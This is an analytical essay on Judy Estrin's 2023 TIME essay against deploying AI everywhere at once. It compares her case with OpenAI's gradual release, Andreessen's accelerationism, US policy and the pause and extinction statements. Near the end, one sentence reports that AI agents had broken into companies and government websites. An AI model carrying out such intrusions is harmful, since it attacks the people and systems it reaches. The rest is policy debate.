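# Judy Estrin's 2023 TIME essay against rolling out AI everywhere at once

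## Who Judy Estrin is and what she argued

Judy Estrin, an American network engineer and entrepreneur, argued in *The Case Against AI Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that a small number of technology leaders were wrongly presenting the rapid spread of artificial intelligence as inevitable, and that people who run companies and governments could slow it down. TIME published the essay, which is about a thousand words long, on 11 August 2023. Estrin was writing mainly about generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, code or other content, such as the models behind ChatGPT. She opposed companies releasing AI to the public before anyone understands its effects and before rules for it exist. This practice could be called deploy-first rollout, though she does not use the term.

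Estrin coined the term "Authoritarian Intelligence", a play on the initials AI, for AI that a few technology leaders steer while presenting their vision of society as the only possible path. The word "authoritarian" describes those leaders, and Estrin does not claim that the software itself wants power.

### From the early internet to ChatGPT

As a graduate student at Stanford in the 1970s, Estrin worked in the research group of Vint Cerf, one of the two designers of TCP/IP, the protocols that let computers on different networks exchange data. She helped test the first versions, according to Faces of Open Source's *Judy Estrin*. She later co-founded eight companies, three of which went public or were sold, according to SiliconANGLE's *‘Oops, we broke democracy’* (2019). The first, Bridge Communications, began selling equipment for linking office networks in the early 1980s. Cisco, the largest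 maker of such equipment, bought a later one in 1998 and made her its chief technology officer, a post she held until 2000. She also sat on the boards of FedEx (1989–2010) and Disney (1998–2014).

Estrin was one of the internet's builders in the 1970s and 80s, and in the essay she describes how they shared power. She also spent years on the boards of a delivery company and an entertainment company, among the people who decide whether a large firm adopts a new technology. She appeals to those people at the end of the essay. She writes that she cringes at the title "Mother of the Cloud" and that she has never had such mixed feelings about an innovation.

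OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, less than nine months before the essay appeared. Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine in February 2023. In March, OpenAI released GPT-4, then the leading frontier model (one of the most capable AI models of its time), Anthropic released Claude, and Google opened its chatbot Bard to the public. Meta followed in July with Llama 2, an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. OpenAI defended its releases as iterative deployment, in which developers and society learn from each step before the next, stronger system arrives. The investor Marc Andreessen wanted more speed, a position called accelerationism.

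### Earlier warnings, and the idea of friction

Estrin had been making parts of her argument for years. *Judy Estrin*, a list of her public appearances from her company, JLabs, includes a September 2014 TEDx talk called "Balancing Our Digital Diets". In September 2018 she published two long essays on Medium, "Authoritarian Technology: Attention!" and "Authoritarian Technology: Reclaiming Control".

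SiliconANGLE, a technology news site, interviewed her a few months later and summarised her complaints that technology had become pervasive, that companies now sought domination where they had once sought success, and that the drive for frictionless connection was squeezing out ordinary social life. She dated the change to the previous ten or twelve years. She thought it happened partly because universities and companies had taught engineers "transactional thinking", which deals with the problem at hand, and had neglected systems thinking, which follows the consequences of a fix through everything connected to it. This was why she said an apology is not enough if the result of moving fast is "Oops, we broke democracy".

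AI was a side issue in that interview, described as a "powerful weapon or tool" whose use needed some thought. Estrin proposed teaching digital literacy, making companies more open about what they do with data, and rebalancing power through legislation and public pressure. She was already using the word "authoritarian" and making most of the same diagnosis five years before the TIME essay, but about phones and social media. SiliconANGLE's account of the interview includes no proposal to slow a technology's adoption.

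That proposal grew out of her writing about friction, by which she means anything that makes people or institutions stop and think before they adopt a technology or act on an impulse. She explained why people need it in *I Helped Create the Internet, and I’m Worried About What It’s Doing*, an article about young people published in Pacific Standard in spring 2019. The article was part of a series that the magazine produced with the Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences at Stanford. The center announced that the series had begun on 2 April and would come out in batches over six weeks.

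Estrin argues that digital services compete to make things effortless and hold people's attention with algorithms that learn from their behaviour. YouTube queues the next video, Gmail offers a three-word reply, and Google completes a question before the person has finished framing it. She says people who live this way lose some of their tolerance for effort and delayed reward, and then avoid hard things in general, including critical thinking, honest endings to relationships, and the compromises democracy depends on. She writes that "the right level" of friction is critical, so more is not always better. Her first example is the brakes on a bicycle.

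She argues mostly by analogy to nicotine, sugar and opioids, though she concedes that the harms of technology are harder to detect and less understood than those of bad food. She thinks this makes the problem more urgent, because by the time anyone understands the effects, it may be too late. In 2019 she had described friction as something people need in daily life, but by 2023 she was treating it as something for the heads of institutions to apply on purpose.

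### The argument of the TIME essay

Estrin does not number the steps of her argument, and the essay moves between them quickly. They are given below in order, in terms close to her own.

1. A few leaders shape AI. A small number of "tech titans" use their wealth and influence to steer which products companies build and how the rest of society takes them up. They steer the research as well, which matters because research decides what alternatives to today's systems will exist at all. They hide, she says, behind an illusion of natural market forces.

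2. These leaders present large-scale, general-purpose AI as the only way forward, and they have manufactured its air of inevitability. They compete with one another but share an ideology. Estrin objects that AI is a broad field and generative AI one branch of it. She would rather call that branch "Performative AI", since it leans toward production and mimicry, and sometimes fakery, over accuracy or empathy.

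3. The rollout works in steps. Companies, investors, media and influencers herald the next big thing and whip up a frenzy around it. They borrow words from common values, such as "democratization", "creativity", "open" and "safe". Designers remove friction, so that people act on impulse, and the promise of convenience draws them in. Promoters dismiss anyone who pushes back as ignorant or as a threat to global competition, and nobody wants to hear the word Luddite. Technology leaders then call for limited, friendly regulation, and the process carries on until the technology is "fully enmeshed in our society".

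4. Social media followed this path, along with smartphones and cloud computing. The public did not ask whether one enormous "town square", full of behavioural manipulation and harmful algorithmic feeds, was the only way to find like-minded people or be heard. Polarization and toxic conversation came of it. Big Tech gained most, other industries hurried their own disruption along by joining in, and civic leaders used the new tools to grow their brands when they should have been explaining the risks.

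5. All the risks deserve attention, the long-term existential ones and those already here. Disinformation, loss of privacy and biased decisions are eroding trust now. Nobody yet fully understands how many jobs AI will remove, how fast, or what it will do to the environment. Beneath these lies a loss of human agency. People who prize "intelligence" above everything else may become more like machines, and they may have no say in who decides what is good for them.

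6. Distributed power leads to better decisions. When engineers were building the internet's infrastructure in the 1970s and 80s, large and small companies, vendors and customers, and business and government all held some power over the outcome. Those checks and balances, Estrin writes, produced better decisions and less risk.

Estrin's argument relies heavily on the comparison with social media. Without it, her account of frenzy, borrowed words and mild regulation would be a complaint about marketing, since plenty of harmless products arrive with hype. She recalls the early internet to show that a technology can spread widely without a handful of firms directing it. Whether her premises hold depends partly on evidence that an opinion piece of this length has no room for.

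Some of the support Estrin gives is her own earlier work. She says product designers learn in behavioural psychology classes to eliminate friction, and links to her article in Pacific Standard, which describes "sophisticated psychological tricks" on the big platforms but mentions no such classes. She also links to the first of her 2018 essays for the internet's early years. Citing herself is less of a problem there because she was present, though the essay is still one participant's recollection.

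### Snyder's politics of inevitability

Estrin draws on the historian Timothy Snyder for her claim about manufactured inevitability. His term "politics of inevitability" names the belief that the future will be more of the present, that there are no alternatives, and that nothing can therefore be done. In a talk for the website Big Think, Snyder traced the American version to the end of communism in 1989, when Americans came to assume that the market must lead to democracy and technology to enlightenment. Snyder argued that people who believe this stop paying attention, so they leave offshore wealth and shell companies unregulated and fail to notice when social platforms draw users into a politics of "us and them". Estrin's application of the idea to technology follows Snyder's own.

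Snyder restated it in *Mapping the road to unfreedom*, replying to three scholars, among them Peter Verovšek, who had reviewed his book *The Road to Unfreedom* (2018). If progress is inevitable, he wrote, citizens have no reason to ask what they should do to further a good political order. The claim that the future will hold more keeps people from asking what is good. Estrin makes a similar complaint that the story told about AI allows "no discussion of underlying values."

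Unlike Snyder, though, Estrin takes the feeling of inevitability as "evidence of an act of manipulation" and calls it an authoritarian use of narrative. Snyder compares the politics of inevitability to sleepwalking, because people blind themselves to alternatives without realizing it, and left and right each have their own version. He connects present-day authoritarianism, above all Vladimir Putin's Russia, with the "politics of eternity", in which a nation forever relives its injuries at the hands of enemies. In his account, complacent democracies fall into the politics of inevitability, which opens the way to the politics of eternity once some shock has destroyed the faith in progress.

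The inference that people feel AI is inevitable because somebody made them feel that way is therefore Estrin's own, and she offers little support for it beyond her description of how Silicon Valley behaves. A technology may also feel inevitable because many people like using it. Elsewhere in the essay she writes of a "bottom-up culture of inevitability" and "collective group think". These phrases fit Snyder's account better, since neither implies that anyone is manipulating people.

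Verovšek could not tell whether Snyder thought inevitability, the concept Estrin borrowed, was as enslaving as eternity or the lesser evil, and asked for a fuller discussion of it. Kacper Szulecki, another of the three reviewers, pointed out that inevitability and eternity are both ideal types, simplified models that no real society matches, and found inevitability much less clear than eternity.

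### The remedy and its gaps

Estrin concludes that AI everywhere at once "is not inevitable", and that leaders in the private and public sectors can slow the frenzy through "acts of friction". She explains the phrase only as "simply not giving in", to Silicon Valley or to group think. This would allow time for national and international policy that distributes power and protects human rights, and for independent funding and ethics guidelines to sustain a research community outside the large companies.

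Estrin gives no example of an act of friction. A school board that declined to buy a chatbot tutor until someone other than the seller had tested it would presumably count, as would a ministry that refused to let an opaque system decide benefit claims. In both cases the customer can refuse, and the remedy depends on having enough such customers. It is less effective against a free chatbot that people can use at home without anyone's permission.

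Estrin ends the essay by hoping that, with the right priorities and guardrails, AI can advance science, cure diseases, build new industries and "expand joy" while preserving human dignity. She does not ask for a ban or moratorium, unlike the March 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems.

Estrin does not specify in the essay which uses of AI leaders should delay, for how long, or what would end the delay. A hospital director who agreed with the whole essay would still not know whether to hold back a program that drafts letters, one that reads X-rays, or both, or what finding would settle the question. Estrin dismisses "limited, friendly regulation" as part of the usual pattern but does not describe regulation that would satisfy her. She names no AI company, executive or product. Some of the vagueness is due to the format, since a short opinion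 piece in a general magazine has little room for a deployment schedule, but she did not return to the subject in TIME, whose page on her lists no other article. The vagueness also makes it hard to tell whether anyone took her advice.

### Reception

The essay drew few published responses, and they were mostly favorable. Amid Amidi, editor-in-chief of the animation news site Cartoon Brew, told readers that if they read only one opinion piece on AI, it should be this one. He wrote with visual artists in mind, whose most pressing concern was generative AI, and he particularly enjoyed the passage on how the industry makes a technology seem inevitable. He was less hopeful than Estrin about the remedy. He thought the industry had the resources and dedication to popularize harmful technologies regardless of the consequences, and that meaningful change would take far more effort than complaining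 on social media.

The most substantial endorsement came from the OSET Foundation, a group concerned with election technology. Its post *What Judy Said; Seriously* stresses that Estrin "is not anti-AI" and adds a concrete case, which her essay lacks. A well-intentioned chatbot for advice on eating disorders gave counterproductive answers that could have harmed people seeking help. The post predicts similar trouble from a hastily built "voter assistance" chatbot. It also takes up her point about research, complaining that current work chases lucrative start-ups and neglects public benefit and safety, and it asks for practical studies of how election offices could use AI responsibly. Yet it calls AI technologies "here, quite usable" and "not going away". It accepts the arrival of AI as settled and takes Estrin to be arguing about how AI should be adopted, which is probably the best reading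 of her.

On 12 August 2023, Per Axbom wrote in a short recommendation tagged "DigitalEthics" that Estrin was "on fire". Axbom was surprised by her warning that people may get no say in who decides what is in their best interest. Digital Watch's *The threat of Authoritarian Intelligence* summarised the essay without disputing any of it.

Web searches turn up no published rebuttal, but that is little evidence of how strong her case is. The people she criticised had no particular reason to answer an essay that did not name them, and those who favoured rapid release were making their arguments elsewhere.

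## The case for releasing AI quickly and widely

People who want AI released quickly and widely give two different reasons. OpenAI argued that releasing weak systems is the safest way to learn how to handle strong ones. Marc Andreessen argued that AI will do so much good that holding it back is harmful. The US government has since turned much of his view into policy. Both were making a general case, not replying to Estrin. OpenAI's main statement, from February 2023, and Andreessen's first essay, from that June, appeared before hers.

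### Learning from weaker systems first

OpenAI set out its case for early release in *Planning for AGI and beyond*. The company defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. It wrote that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, and that what seems right in theory often turns out strangely in practice. It argued that a developer who kept every system in the laboratory until it was very powerful would have only one chance to get the release right and no experience to draw on. Releasing weaker systems first would let developers make their early mistakes when those mistakes do less harm.

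The same schedule also gives politicians time to write rules for something they have used, lets the economy adjust in stages, and lets people work out what they want from AI while the stakes are fairly low. OpenAI added that wide access leads to more research, brings in ideas from more people and decentralizes power. On this view, keeping AI secret would not give society useful time to think, because people would have no systems to examine.

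This is a difficulty for Estrin because some effects of a technology appear only in use. Nobody could have studied how pupils use a chatbot for homework before pupils had one. But a trial in a few schools would have shown some of these effects, and OpenAI's reasoning does not justify including the general public in the first trial, as happened with ChatGPT.

OpenAI said it would "significantly change our plans around continuous deployment" if the balance between the benefits and harms of release shifted. The harms included helping malicious actors, disrupting society and speeding up an unsafe race. OpenAI gave no measure for judging when the balance had shifted and left that decision largely to itself, although it wanted independent audits before new releases and public standards for withdrawing a model. It also cited a cap on its shareholders' returns as protection against the temptation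 to release something dangerous for money, but it dropped the cap when it restructured in October 2025.

OpenAI also expected that developers would probably need to slow down together at critical moments. A slowdown might be needed to give society time to adapt, even if engineers had solved the technical safety problems. Estrin wanted to slow down for nearly the same reason, but she was thinking of the systems already on sale, while OpenAI was thinking of later ones.

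OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, written after the company began releasing models that reason at length before they answer, helps explain why it expected step-by-step learning to work. OpenAI used to picture AGI arriving as a sudden jump from toy problems to world-changing ones. In that case, developers can learn little from today's systems, and the best they can do is practise by treating them with more caution than their power deserves. OpenAI did this with GPT-2, an early text generator that it at first withheld for fear of misuse. It now expects a series of systems, each somewhat more useful than the last, and believes the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one. OpenAI says that whether people saw the release of ChatGPT as a setback for safety or a chance to learn depended on which of these futures they expected.

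The value of gradual release therefore depends heavily on how much each model differs from the last. If the difference is large, experience with the old model is a poor guide to the new one, and OpenAI concedes part of this when it calls lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive". Gradual release is also better at exposing quick misuse than the slow loss of human agency that worries Estrin. A company may learn within days that users have tricked its chatbot into helping with a crime, but finding out whether children who learned to write with a chatbot reason worse as adults would take many years, and the company would have released several newer models by then.

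OpenAI lists several ways to limit the release of a model whose risks outweigh its benefits. It might test the model in a secure setting, restrict it to trusted users, or release only the tools the model developed.

By June 2026 OpenAI was putting more weight on access. In *Built for broad benefit*, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), compare AI to electricity reaching rural American towns in the 1920s and set the goal of giving everyone on Earth a "personal AGI". They argue that concentrated power makes societies fragile, so the future is safer if many people hold some power. They also want to automate AI research, and expect that AI systems may be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028. Yet they support an international organization that could slow frontier development when needed, because companies and countries find it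 hard to escape the pressure to compete.

Power here mostly means what a person can do with the tool. Someone who uses a chatbot to contest a medical bill has gained something, but has no more say over what OpenAI builds next, which is the kind of power Estrin wrote about. Altman and Pachocki also call for public oversight. They note that cars became broadly beneficial because societies introduced seatbelts, traffic laws, licences and crash tests without stopping people from driving. Many of those protections came long after cars were common, and a great many people died in the meantime, so the example supports Estrin's case about as much as theirs.

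### Andreessen and the cost of slowing down

Andreessen co-founded Andreessen Horowitz, or a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. He wrote *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023) in reaction to what he considered hysteria in Washington, according to Shin (2023). He argued that human intelligence improves almost everything people do and that AI adds to it, so nearly everything should get better. Every child would have a patient tutor and every scientist an assistant. He accepted that AI will help criminals, but answered that the crimes are already illegal and that the police and other defenders can use AI too.

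Andreessen's argument against regulation relies on economist Bruce Yandle's phrase "Baptists and bootleggers". During Prohibition, Baptists supported the ban on alcohol because they believed drink was ruining society, while bootleggers profited because the ban closed legal bars. In Andreessen's version, the Baptists are people who sincerely fear AI, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would profit from rules that small competitors and open-source developers could not meet. He says the bootleggers usually win, even when the Baptists are right. He cites the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis, and notes that the banks then considered "too big to fail" are now much larger. This shows that large firms can thrive under regulation, but the law may not have caused their growth.

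The literary scholar Alan Jacobs, who annotated a copy of Andreessen's essay, objected that Andreessen questions his opponents' motives but never his own, although he gets richer if AI succeeds. The objection is fair, but it doesn't refute his argument about bootleggers, and Estrin also distrusts technology leaders who ask for friendly regulation. They disagree about the response, since Andreessen wants governments to let companies of every size compete, while Estrin wants policy that distributes power. Her remedy also relies partly on customers' choices, such as a school declining to buy a chatbot, which don't require a law that a large company could capture.

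Andreessen ends with China. He writes that its government regards AI as a way to control its population and intends to export it. He sees China winning the race as the greatest risk, so he argues that the West should drive AI into its economy and society "as fast and hard as we possibly can". *Marc Andreessen says his A.I. policy conversations in D.C. 'go very differently'* (Mollman, 2023) reported the next month that mentioning China changed how his talks with policymakers went.

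A country that slows AI down alone puts itself at a disadvantage, because it cannot make its rivals slow down too. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes a single country will add friction to AI's rollout. This argument for speed is strongest for military uses and for research on frontier models. It is less clear what China would gain if an American school waited a year to buy an AI tutor, unless so many customers waited that American developers ran short of money.

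A later version of the argument is about open-weight models. In a16z's *Ben Horowitz* (2026), Andreessen's partner argues that the United States kept its best models closed but failed to protect their secrets. Meanwhile, American companies and universities adopted models from the Chinese firm DeepSeek, along with whatever values its developers had trained into them. Horowitz seems more worried that everyone else will build on a Chinese model than that China will build the best one.

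Two months after Estrin's essay, Andreessen (2023) put his case in more absolute terms in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, explicitly calling for accelerationism. He argued that economies can grow by adding people, using more natural resources or improving their technology, and that because people and resources are limited, lasting growth must come from technology. A Gizmodo writer called the manifesto an apology for "unrestrained capitalism". In response, *Critics of Marc Andreessen's Techno-Optimist Manifesto fail basic economics* defended the manifesto's account of growth. Economists widely accept that long-run growth depends on technology, but that claim concerns decades and does not settle whether a company should release a particular product this year or next.

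Andreessen went on to claim that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that deaths AI could have prevented are a form of murder. Without the word "murder", this is a serious argument. Officials have more reason to fear acting too early than too late, because the family of someone killed by a faulty product will grieve and may sue, while usually nobody knows who would have lived if a product had come sooner.

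But a delay can also save lives. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a diagnostic system would save 1,000 lives a year. Six months of extra testing would then lead to 500 deaths that the system would have prevented. If the testing has a one-in-five chance of catching a fault that would otherwise kill 3,000 people, it saves 600 lives on average and is worth the wait. With a one-in-ten chance, it saves only 300, fewer than are lost to the delay. Andreessen leaves no room for this comparison when he says "any", and many AI products, such as image generators, have little to do with saving lives.

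### Nordhaus and the 2% figure

Andreessen also answers the worry that a few companies will take most of the gains from AI. In the June essay, he wrote that the owner of a technology gets richest by selling it to everybody, and that this was why Microsoft and Google were already giving chatbots away. In the manifesto, he wrote that the economist William Nordhaus has shown that the creators of a technology keep about 2% of the economic value it produces, while the rest goes to society.

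The figure comes from a 2004 paper in which Nordhaus estimated what he called Schumpeterian profits, the profits a firm earns from innovating beyond the ordinary return on its investment. He compared productivity with profits across American business outside farming from 1948 to 2001. He estimated that innovators at first kept about 7% of the gains, and that this share shrank by about a fifth each year as rivals caught up. If an innovation was worth $100 a year to society, the innovator would keep $7 in the first year, $5.60 in the second and less than $1 a year after ten years. Over the whole life of the innovation, with later years counting for less, the innovator's share comes to about 2.2%.

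In *Who Gains from Innovation?*, NBER's summary of the paper, Nordhaus admits that such estimates may seem implausibly low. He pointed out that American nonfinancial corporations had earned an average after-tax return of 5.9% a year over the previous 40 years, very close to their cost of capital. If innovators had kept much more of the value they created, profits should have been higher.

This is good evidence that customers usually gain far more from a new technology than its makers do, and it counts against Estrin's remark that Big Tech gained most from social media. But it doesn't show how much a few dominant firms keep. Companies whose ideas earned them nothing extra lower the average, and a company that holds off its rivals for longer will keep more than 2%. The data also stop in 2001, before Facebook existed. Even a small share can be a large sum when few firms divide it. If AI produced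 $10 trillion of value, 2% would be $200 billion, or $50 billion each for four companies.

Andreessen would reply that no company will hold off its rivals for long, since he believes that markets prevent monopolies. Fortune (2023) noted that the manifesto lists monopolies and cartels as enemies. But the 2% figure is low partly because competition eroded profits in the years Nordhaus studied, so it cannot prove that competition will do the same in AI. It also does not address Estrin's main complaint, about who makes the decisions, because a company that keeps 2% of the value can still decide by itself what to build and when to release it.

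### The US government's "try-first" policy

The Trump administration took up several of these arguments in *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published on 23 July 2025. According to Andrews, in *White House unveils AI Action Plan*, the plan concentrates on removing barriers to innovation and adoption, including state rules. It describes a race for global dominance and includes a version of the bootlegger argument, Vice President JD Vance's warning that heavy regulation would "unfairly benefit incumbents".

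One passage in the plan's first part is about the customers Estrin was addressing. The White House wrote that the bottleneck was now slow adoption, especially in large, established organizations, and no longer necessarily a shortage of AI models or tools. It gave health care as its example. To speed adoption, the plan calls for a "try-first" culture across American industry.

Estrin would call much of this slowness friction, and welcome it. The reasons the White House gives for it include complicated regulation, but also distrust, poor understanding of the technology and a lack of clear standards for managing risk. A hospital that waits because no such standards exist is behaving sensibly, and pressure to try the product first won't create them.

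The plan does address some of that gap. It proposes national standards for AI in fields such as health care, energy and agriculture, and measurements of how much AI raises productivity in realistic tasks. It also proposes regulatory sandboxes, where companies that agree to share their data and results can deploy and test AI quickly, supervised by a regulator such as the Food and Drug Administration. If a sandbox's failures were published, other hospitals would have a reason to adopt or refuse a product. But the plan also directs agencies to find and repeal rules that "unnecessarily hinder" AI, and to consider a state's AI laws when awarding federal AI funding.

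Andreessen still holds a similar view of the barriers to progress. At a Washington research institute, Andreessen and Girishankar (2026) discussed his argument that many of the biggest barriers are institutional and come from regulation, policy choices and limited infrastructure.

### Where the supporters of rapid release disagree

OpenAI and Andreessen both want everyone to have AI, but they disagree about whether it is dangerous in itself. Andreessen calls the idea that AI might decide to kill people a "category error" because, he argues, a machine has no more wishes than a toaster. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it would operate as if the risks were existential. Gradualists such as OpenAI release AI because they think it is risky and want to learn how to control it. They can therefore accept slowing down if what they learn is bad enough, whereas accelerationists such as Andreessen see slowing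 down itself as the harm.

Altman and Pachocki support an international body that could slow frontier development. To Andreessen, that would look much like the cartel of government-approved companies he warned about in June 2023. Andreessen's plan has no point at which developers should stop. If a release went badly, OpenAI would have to consider changing course under its own condition, whereas Andreessen would prosecute whoever had misused the system and give the defenders more AI.

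## How her appeal differs from other calls to slow AI

Estrin's essay followed several months of public warnings about AI. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which more than 31,000 people have signed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who had warned about superhuman AI for some two decades, thought the letter asked for too little. He explained why in a TIME article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough* (2023), which called for a worldwide halt.

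Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell objected to the letter for nearly the opposite reason. They thought it dwelt on imaginary dangers. The letter had cited their 2021 paper, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", which criticized large language models for their biases and environmental impact. They replied through Gebru's research institute, DAIR, in the *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. At the end of May, the Center for AI Safety released its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

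| Appeal (2023) | What to slow | Who must act | Main ground | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | AI laboratories, or governments if the laboratories do not act quickly | Loss of control over AI, along with propaganda and lost jobs | At least six months |
| Yudkowsky | All large training runs | Governments, by force if necessary | Superhuman AI would probably kill everyone | Indefinitely |
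| Center for AI Safety | Nothing specified | Nobody named | Extinction | No period |
| Bender, Gebru and colleagues, through DAIR | No general slowdown; they want rules for how companies behave | Regulators | Exploited workers, synthetic media, concentrated power | No period |
| Estrin | Adoption of AI across society | Leaders of companies and public bodies | A few leaders' control over everyone else, along with all the other risks | Until policy is ready, with no date |

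### Training or adoption

The Future of Life Institute wanted a handful of companies to stop training larger models for six months. It explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that the pause would not cover AI research in general or the use of systems already on the market. Estrin was worried about those existing systems. A school district could still have bought a GPT-4 tutor for each of its pupils during the pause, even if every laboratory had obeyed the letter. Estrin's advice, if every school and hospital had followed it, would not have stopped a laboratory with patient investors from training larger models.

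The two appeals also rest on different views of the AI labs. OpenAI had written in February 2023 that developers might at some point need to get independent review before training new systems and agree to limit the growth of computing power. The Future of Life Institute quoted this and answered, "That point is now." It suspected that the labs wanted a pause but were afraid to stop alone, so a public commitment by all of them would ease the pressure to continue. Estrin, who had no such hope, wrote that large companies "protect themselves at the expense of everyone else" while talking about safety, which helps explain why she appealed to their customers and to governments.

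Still, one passage in the letter closely resembles her essay. Its signatories asked whether people should automate away all jobs and whether they should risk losing control of civilization, and insisted that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". But they were much more specific than Estrin about what should happen during the delay, asking for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks on synthetic content, liability for harm and public money for safety research.

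Mitchell complained in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. The institute replied that the amount of computation used in training is a good proxy for a system's power, so a pause could apply above some threshold. That answer is usable, though the letter set no threshold. Estrin's appeal is harder to make precise, because no single number separates a harmless use of AI in a hospital from a dangerous one.

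Yudkowsky rejected a voluntary pause. He wanted governments to shut down the large computer clusters that train AI, with no exception for militaries, and to enforce the halt even at some risk of nuclear war. He believed a single laboratory anywhere could kill everyone by building a superhuman system before anyone knew how to control it. If he is right, Estrin's remedy would hardly help, since a hospital that declines to buy a chatbot does nothing to stop such a laboratory. But stopping all training would not deal with her worry either, because employers and public offices could still hand their decisions to the systems they already had.

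### Extinction and present harm

The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the extinction statement. They could sign without changing any plans because the statement contains no request to slow down. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), none of Meta's leaders had signed. The press release also called for action on harms AI was already causing, but the statement itself is only about extinction.

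This is the only one of the four appeals that Estrin seems to refer to. She writes that "Eliminating humanity is not the only way to wipe out our humanity", and links those words to a New York Times article on the statement. Without denying the danger of extinction, she argues that people could survive and still lose their say over how they live, and that the leaders warning of extinction may be causing that loss.

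Bender, Gebru and their colleagues came closest to her argument about power. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* quotes their list of present harms: the exploitation of workers and "massive data theft", an explosion of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. Estrin covers the second and third but doesn't mention the people who label training data for low pay. The four researchers also denied that the race to build larger systems was inevitable, calling it "not a preordained path where our only choice is how fast to run". They blamed the profit motive, as does Estrin, but she thinks technology leaders also want to impose their view of what a human being is.

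That sentence about the path is a useful test of any call for delay, because a society that slows down and then continues in the same direction gains little except time. Estrin's appeal passes in principle, since she wants to use the time to spread power more widely, but her plans for doing so are vague.

Estrin disagreed with the four researchers about existential risk. They ranked it below present harms and, in a passage quoted in Information Age's *A strange ideology is behind the AI pause*, called the pause letter's "powerful digital minds" imaginary. They feared that such language makes people trust chatbots too much and hides the responsibility of the companies that build them. Estrin wanted both existential risk and present harms addressed. The Future of Life Institute said much the same in its own defence, calling them "not mutually exclusive challenges".

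Estrin does not address whether present harms and future hazards compete for politicians' limited time, which is partly an empirical question. Others also refused to choose between them. In 2023 VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement* reported that Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser, had cited a working group's view that present harms and uncertain future hazards both deserve urgent attention. Nelson had just shared a statement against AI harms whose signatories included Gebru and researchers at Google DeepMind. Some readers also saw merit in both Estrin's argument and that of the four researchers. Axbom, for example, recommended the researchers' reply in March and praised Estrin's essay in August.

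Estrin was not alone in comparing AI with social media. The Conversation's *I used to work at Google and now I’m an AI researcher*, written in response to the pause letter, also cites the disruption that social media caused as a reason for going slowly, but does so in support of the letter. The comparison can therefore justify a pause in training as easily as a delay in adoption, and Estrin needs her further argument about customers and power to make the case for delaying adoption in particular.

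### Where she fits in the debate

*AI Risks*, a 2023 essay by Schneier and Nathan Sanders, divided the people arguing about AI into three camps. "Doomsayers" fear that AI will destroy or enslave humanity. "Reformers" want to fix existing harms, such as racist policing, sexist hiring systems and badly paid contract work. "Warriors" talk about national security and the race with China, some of them sincerely and some for money. Schneier and Sanders agreed with the reformers and considered the doomsayers' warnings a distraction.

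Of the camps Schneier and Sanders describe, Estrin is closest to the reformers, but the label fits her badly. She wants action on existential risk, which they treat as the defining concern of doomsayers. She only mentions biased decisions among present harms, and her essay focuses on harm to human agency, which is much harder to document than bias in a hiring system. She also came to the subject from the boards of large companies, whereas many of the reformers they describe were close to communities that algorithms had treated unfairly. She has least in common with the warriors, because she lists the "threat to global competition" among the charges that promoters use to silence critics.

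The classification starts from the danger each group fears most, while Estrin starts from who decides. Schneier and Sanders also start there in their own argument. They call the debate "a contest about control and power", and propose stronger limits on corporations and a publicly run AI project to compete with private ones. Estrin's independent research community would serve a similar purpose. But Schneier and Sanders disagree with her about delay. They thought it unrealistic "to simply hit pause" because many of the doomsayers were still building AI as fast as they could.

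A commenter on Schneier's website objected that many people expected human-level AI within ten years, so fear of it no longer depended on caring about the distant future. The objection has become stronger since then. By November 2026, AI agents had broken into companies and government websites, and consumer groups were citing those break-ins alongside warnings about the end of humanity.

### Prohibition, lawsuits and data centers

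On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute followed up with a shorter and stricter demand. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be built safely and the public strongly supports building it. The institute's website showed 134,015 signatures in 2026. Early signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon.

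The institute had replaced the six-month period with two conditions, which makes its demand better designed than the pause letter's, although somebody would still have to decide when the conditions were met. The requirement of public support is close to Estrin's complaint that people may have no say in who decides what is good for them. In Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), the institute cites its own poll, in which 64% of Americans wanted superintelligence to wait for scientific agreement that it is safe and only 5% supported the current unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that 95% did not want a race to superintelligence, but that figure counts undecided respondents as opponents.

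In substance, though, the statement has little to do with Estrin's remedy. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) described it as a ban, while Stuart Russell, who signed it, said it was not a ban "or even a moratorium in the usual sense", but either way it concerns future systems. A person could sign it and still support putting a chatbot in every classroom now. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader who also signed, wanted people to develop powerful AI tools rapidly as long as they stopped short of superintelligence. The institute's Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026 is closer to Estrin's position, because it opposes replacing people with AI in ways that concentrate power in unaccountable institutions, and calls for AI that protects dignity.

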